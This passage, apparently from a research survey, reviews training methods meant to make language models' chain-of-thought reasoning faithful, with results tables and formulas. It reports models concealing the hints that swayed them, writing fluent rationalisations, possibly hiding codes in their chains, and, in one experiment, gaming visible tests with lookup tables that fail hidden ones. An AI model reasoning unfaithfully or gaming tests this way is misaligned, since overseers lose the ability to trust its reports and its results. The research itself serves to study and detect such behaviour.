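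As a remedy, Holvoet added a loss term that penalises differences between the outputs of the predictor and the separately trained BERT model on the same selection. This reduced the accuracy gap between the two from 7 points to 1 in the best models when the selector could keep 20% of the text, but increased it from 3 points to 12 when the selector could keep only 10%.

### Answering from the reasoning alone

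A chain of thought can replace the selected words. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write a short chain $c$ about a question, then removed the question and had the same model answer from the chain. The reward compares the probability of the right answer $a$ with its probability under the untrained model $p_0$, which uses its own chain $c_0$:

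$$r = \log p_\theta(a \mid c) - \log p_0(a \mid c_0).$$

They also trained a version that could still see the question when it answered:

| Questions | Before training | Answers from the chain alone | Also sees the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| School science (ARC Challenge) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
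| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| Arithmetic word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, but by 13.2 on MMLU. The gains over the untrained model partly reflect learning the format, because the untrained model's 21.4% on MMLU is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

When Viteri and colleagues corrupted the chains, the model without access to the question lost 8.9 points more on average than the model with access. This largely follows from the design, since the model with access could still use the question.

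As in select-then-predict models, the answer could leak, because the model could work it out while reading the question and then store it in the chain. Viteri and colleagues consider a hidden code unlikely, partly because training penalises chains to which the original model assigns low probability. Llama's chains also helped other models, including the much weaker GPT-2, predict the answers. That is good evidence against a hidden code, but a chain that states the answer openly and then justifies it would also help other models. Viteri and colleagues accept this limit and claim only that the chain is sufficient for the answer, not that it mirrors the model's internal computation.

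### Training on altered rationales

Two methods from 2023 show the model the question but also try to make it respond to changes in the rationale. In *PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a language model with 20 billion parameters writes a rationale for each answer option, and a T5 model with 220 million parameters then uses the question and the rationales to choose an option.

In training, T5 also sees altered rationales $R'$, which are either hidden or have 30% of their tokens replaced at random. For these, it learns to be less confident. With $K$ options, the target probability for option $a$ is

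$$Q'(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,Q(a) + \frac{\varepsilon}{K},$$

where $Q(a)$ is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, and $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1. The counterfactual loss, which is added to the ordinary one, is

$$L_{\text{PINTO}} = -\sum_{a} Q'(a)\,\log P(a \mid q, R').$$

With five options and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the right option has a target probability of 0.6 and each of the others has 0.1. The right option still has the highest target when the rationale is missing, so this loss also teaches T5 to find the answer from the question alone.

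That may explain why the dependence stayed weak. When Wang and colleagues supplied rationales written for a different question, PINTO's accuracy on commonsense questions fell by 2.6 points, compared with 0.9 for a model trained without the extra loss. PINTO was more accurate overall, at 61.7% compared with 58.7% for T5 without rationales, and had the highest accuracy in all five tests in which the researchers trained the models on one dataset and tested them on another.

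Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *SCOTT*, require the answer itself to change. A large teacher model writes a rationale for the right answer $a$, and another rationale, $r'$, for a wrong answer $a'$. A smaller student learns to write the good rationale followed by $a$, and to give $a'$ when it receives $r'$. If $t_i$ are the tokens of the good rationale and the right answer, and $t'_j$ those of the wrong answer, the total loss is

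$$L = -\sum_i \log P(t_i \mid q, t_{<i}) - \sum_j \log P(t'_j \mid q, r', t'_{<j}).$$

The second sum is the counterfactual loss, which trains the student to answer according to the rationale it is given. Asked whether black-tailed jackrabbits fear the European wildcat, the student should answer no if the rationale says the wildcat doesn't hunt them and yes if the rationale says it does.

The question alone no longer determines the answer. However, a keyword at the start of each example marks the rationale as factual or counterfactual, so a student could learn to follow the rationale only when the counterfactual keyword is present.

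Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness by how much a rationale helped another model predict the student's answer. They cite Hase and colleagues' measure, but their formula omits its adjustment for rationales that give the answer away. The students in this table had 3 billion parameters and learned from the teacher's most consistent rationales:

| Dataset | Faithfulness, without and with the counterfactual loss | Accuracy, without and with it |
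|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 16.0, 17.9 | 75.3%, 75.4% |
| Yes-or-no questions with implied steps (StrategyQA) | 20.8, 29.4 | 60.6%, 60.8% |
| True-or-false claims (CREAK) | 17.5, 21.9 | 80.2%, 78.5% |
| Questions combining facts (QASC) | 42.7, 45.3 | 64.0%, 63.5% |

Faithfulness rose on every dataset, and accuracy stayed about the same. Larger students were more accurate but less faithful, probably because they could answer more questions without the rationale, as Lanham and colleagues' larger models could. The counterfactual loss helped at all three sizes tested.

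Wang and colleagues also randomly replaced half the tokens in the students' rationales. On the commonsense questions, a student trained on human rationales lost only 1.1 points of accuracy, so it had largely ignored the rationales. The student trained with the counterfactual loss lost 61 points, which would leave it at about 14%. That is below the 20% expected from guessing, so the altered rationales must have done more than remove useful reasoning. They may have led the student to write answers that weren't among the options.

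A model that depends on its reasoning text is also easier to mislead through that text. *CausalFlip* trained some models to write out their causal reasoning and others with the written steps gradually removed, to encourage them to reason internally. Adding an irrelevant passage before the reasoning lowered accuracy more in the models trained to write out the steps.

### Splitting the task

Question decomposition, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues studied in 2023, divides a question into simpler ones. The museum question would be split into where Lind's painting hangs and then who founded the Vessel Museum. If a fresh copy of the model answers the second part without seeing the original question, it needs the museum's name from the first part, so a mistake there affects the final answer. One of Tang and colleagues' models gave the right year for a Guns N' Roses song while naming the wrong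 film. With the parts separated, it would have looked up the song for the wrong film.

Decomposition doesn't stop a model from using a shortcut within each part, such as returning the person named before "founded". The model that writes the sub-questions has also seen the whole question, and could reveal the answer in a sub-question such as "Did Henrik Dahl found the museum?" Errors also accumulate, because every part has to succeed.

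An older design, the neural module network, builds a chain of small networks for each question. Jacovi and Goldberg cite a 2020 objection that such a chain isn't a faithful explanation if a component doesn't do what its name suggests. The chain then gives the steps in the right order but describes them inaccurately.

A conventional program can carry out the final step exactly. Viteri and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Lyu and colleagues in which the model rewrites the question as code or in a formal language, and a separate program executes it. For the museum question, the code might be:

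```
location = {"Lind's painting": "Vessel Museum"}
founder = {"Vessel Museum": "Henrik Dahl"}
answer = founder[location["Lind's painting"]]
```

The program can only follow these lines, so the last step is faithful by construction. Changing "Henrik Dahl" to "Olga Berg" in the second line changes the answer to match. The translation into code is not guaranteed to be faithful. A model that uses the first-name rule could put "Henrik Dahl" in the second line because he comes first in the passage, and the code would look the same as a correct translation. It could also skip the steps and write `answer = "Henrik Dahl"`, though a reader would notice that.

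### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

In reinforcement learning, developers can reward the steps directly. If a checker gives step $i$ of $n$ a score $s_i$, a simple version of the combined reward is

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the steps count. A good checker would catch errors that an outcome reward misses, such as the unsupported step in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Putnam answer.

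But a checker that reads only the text can't detect whether a correct step influenced the answer. For example, a model that picks the first name in the passage as its answer and then writes the correct reasoning steps about the museum gets a full score.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that when the checker is itself a trained model, scoring the whole response encourages fluent, confident rationalisations instead of honest accounts. It reports that models trained on outcomes alone were better at mentioning cues than models trained with rewards for the reasoning text, though it describes the test as narrow.

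Outcome rewards can also make reasoning less faithful. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that alters models' reasoning and checks whether the answer follows, finds that reinforcement learning can have this effect even when answers remain accurate. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the alteration more often changed the later reasoning without changing the answer.

Other proposals reward models for relying on their written steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) suggests removing a random step during training, rewarding the model if its answer changes and penalising it if the answer stays the same. This would discourage padding, but also useful redundancy, such as a check that finds no error. The models that Nikankin and colleagues examined could do without most of the sentences in their chains, so those sentences would count against them. A model might also earn the reward by writing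 reasoning that fails after any change.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward reasoning that helps a simulator predict the model's answers to altered versions of the question. If a chain of thought cites the curator's opinion as the reason for answering "Marta Lind", the simulator can predict that the answer will change if the opinion is removed from the question. If the chain leaves the curator out, the simulator will probably miss the change.

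In experiments with models of up to 235 billion parameters, this training raised a monitor's accuracy by 35 points on questions with added cues. The simulator improved by only 2 points on more general alterations. The improvement didn't carry over to cues that argue against an answer, such as "A curator doubts that it was Dahl". The models may therefore have learned to report one kind of influence, with little improvement in reporting others.

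*Position* (2026) proposes a similar training signal based on the model's own chain of thought. The developer changes whatever the chain presents as decisive and checks whether the answer changes as the chain implies. For example, if the chain relies on the painting hanging in the Vessel Museum, the model should name a different founder when the developer moves the painting to the Northgate Museum.

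### Changing what reinforcement learning strengthens

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, keep the ordinary outcome reward and change how the model learns from it. An ordinary update can strengthen any route from the prompt to a rewarded answer, including one that bypasses the reasoning. They tested four ways to weaken that direct route:

- **Update mask:** during the update, the answer's tokens can't draw directly on the prompt's tokens.
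- **Gradient mask:** the answer can draw on the prompt, but the update doesn't strengthen that connection.
- **CoT Gradient:** only the positions of the reasoning tokens contribute directly to changes in the parameters.
- **FACT:** the update disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, and the model learns to cope.

The model can still read the prompt when it writes and answers, unlike Viteri and colleagues' model.

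In one experiment, a small model learned arithmetic with hints from a "Stanford professor" that were right 75% of the time. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model followed the hints even when they were wrong, and rarely mentioned them. All four methods substantially raised the share of reasoning chains that contained the hinted number. This is a loose measure of openness about the hint, because a chain that calculates the correct answer also contains that number whenever the hint is right.

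A better test changed the hint in either the prompt or the reasoning and compared how much each change affected the answer. After ordinary training, changing the prompt had the larger effect. With three of the four methods, changing the reasoning had about the same effect as changing the prompt, or a larger one. CoT Gradient also gave clearly higher accuracy when the hint was wrong.

In another experiment, models had to repair faulty code and were rewarded for passing tests they could see. They learned to write lookup tables that returned the expected outputs for those tests. Almost all the code passed the visible tests, but only about 32% passed hidden ones. None of the methods stopped the cheating, but CoT Gradient, Update Mask and FACT made it easier to detect. Models trained with these three methods also wrote lookup code in their reasoning much more often than models trained ordinarily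 or with Gradient Mask, which almost never did.

To test whether the benefit carries over to an influence absent from training, Jia and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 test problems. Without hints, CoT Gradient matched ordinary training on accuracy, and both models followed wrong hints about equally often. Ordinary training made the model less likely to mention a hint it had followed, whereas with CoT Gradient explicit mentions stayed stable, and about 90% of these chains referred to the hint at least implicitly. This result is encouraging, but the experiment tested only one new kind of influence.

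Jia and colleagues couldn't include the two masking methods in this test. The computing resources these methods need grow with the square of the text's length, which made them impractical for a model of this size.

### Relying on the text without telling the whole story

These methods can make an answer depend more on the reasoning without making the reasoning a more complete account of what influenced the answer. Jia and colleagues note that a reasoning chain can be necessary for the answer and still omit important information from the prompt.

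Jia and colleagues compared two reasoning models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases, and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 did so in 54.3%. But blocking access to the reasoning changed Qwen3-8B's answers less than the DeepSeek model's. Jia and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the blocking measure, and the measures they prefer rank the models in the opposite order. Qwen3-8B may instead have disclosed the hint's influence more often while depending less on its written reasoning.

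Even a model that can answer only from its reasoning can leave the main influence on its answer out of that reasoning. In the curator example, it could write that Lind founded the Vessel Museum and answer from that sentence alone, without mentioning the curator.
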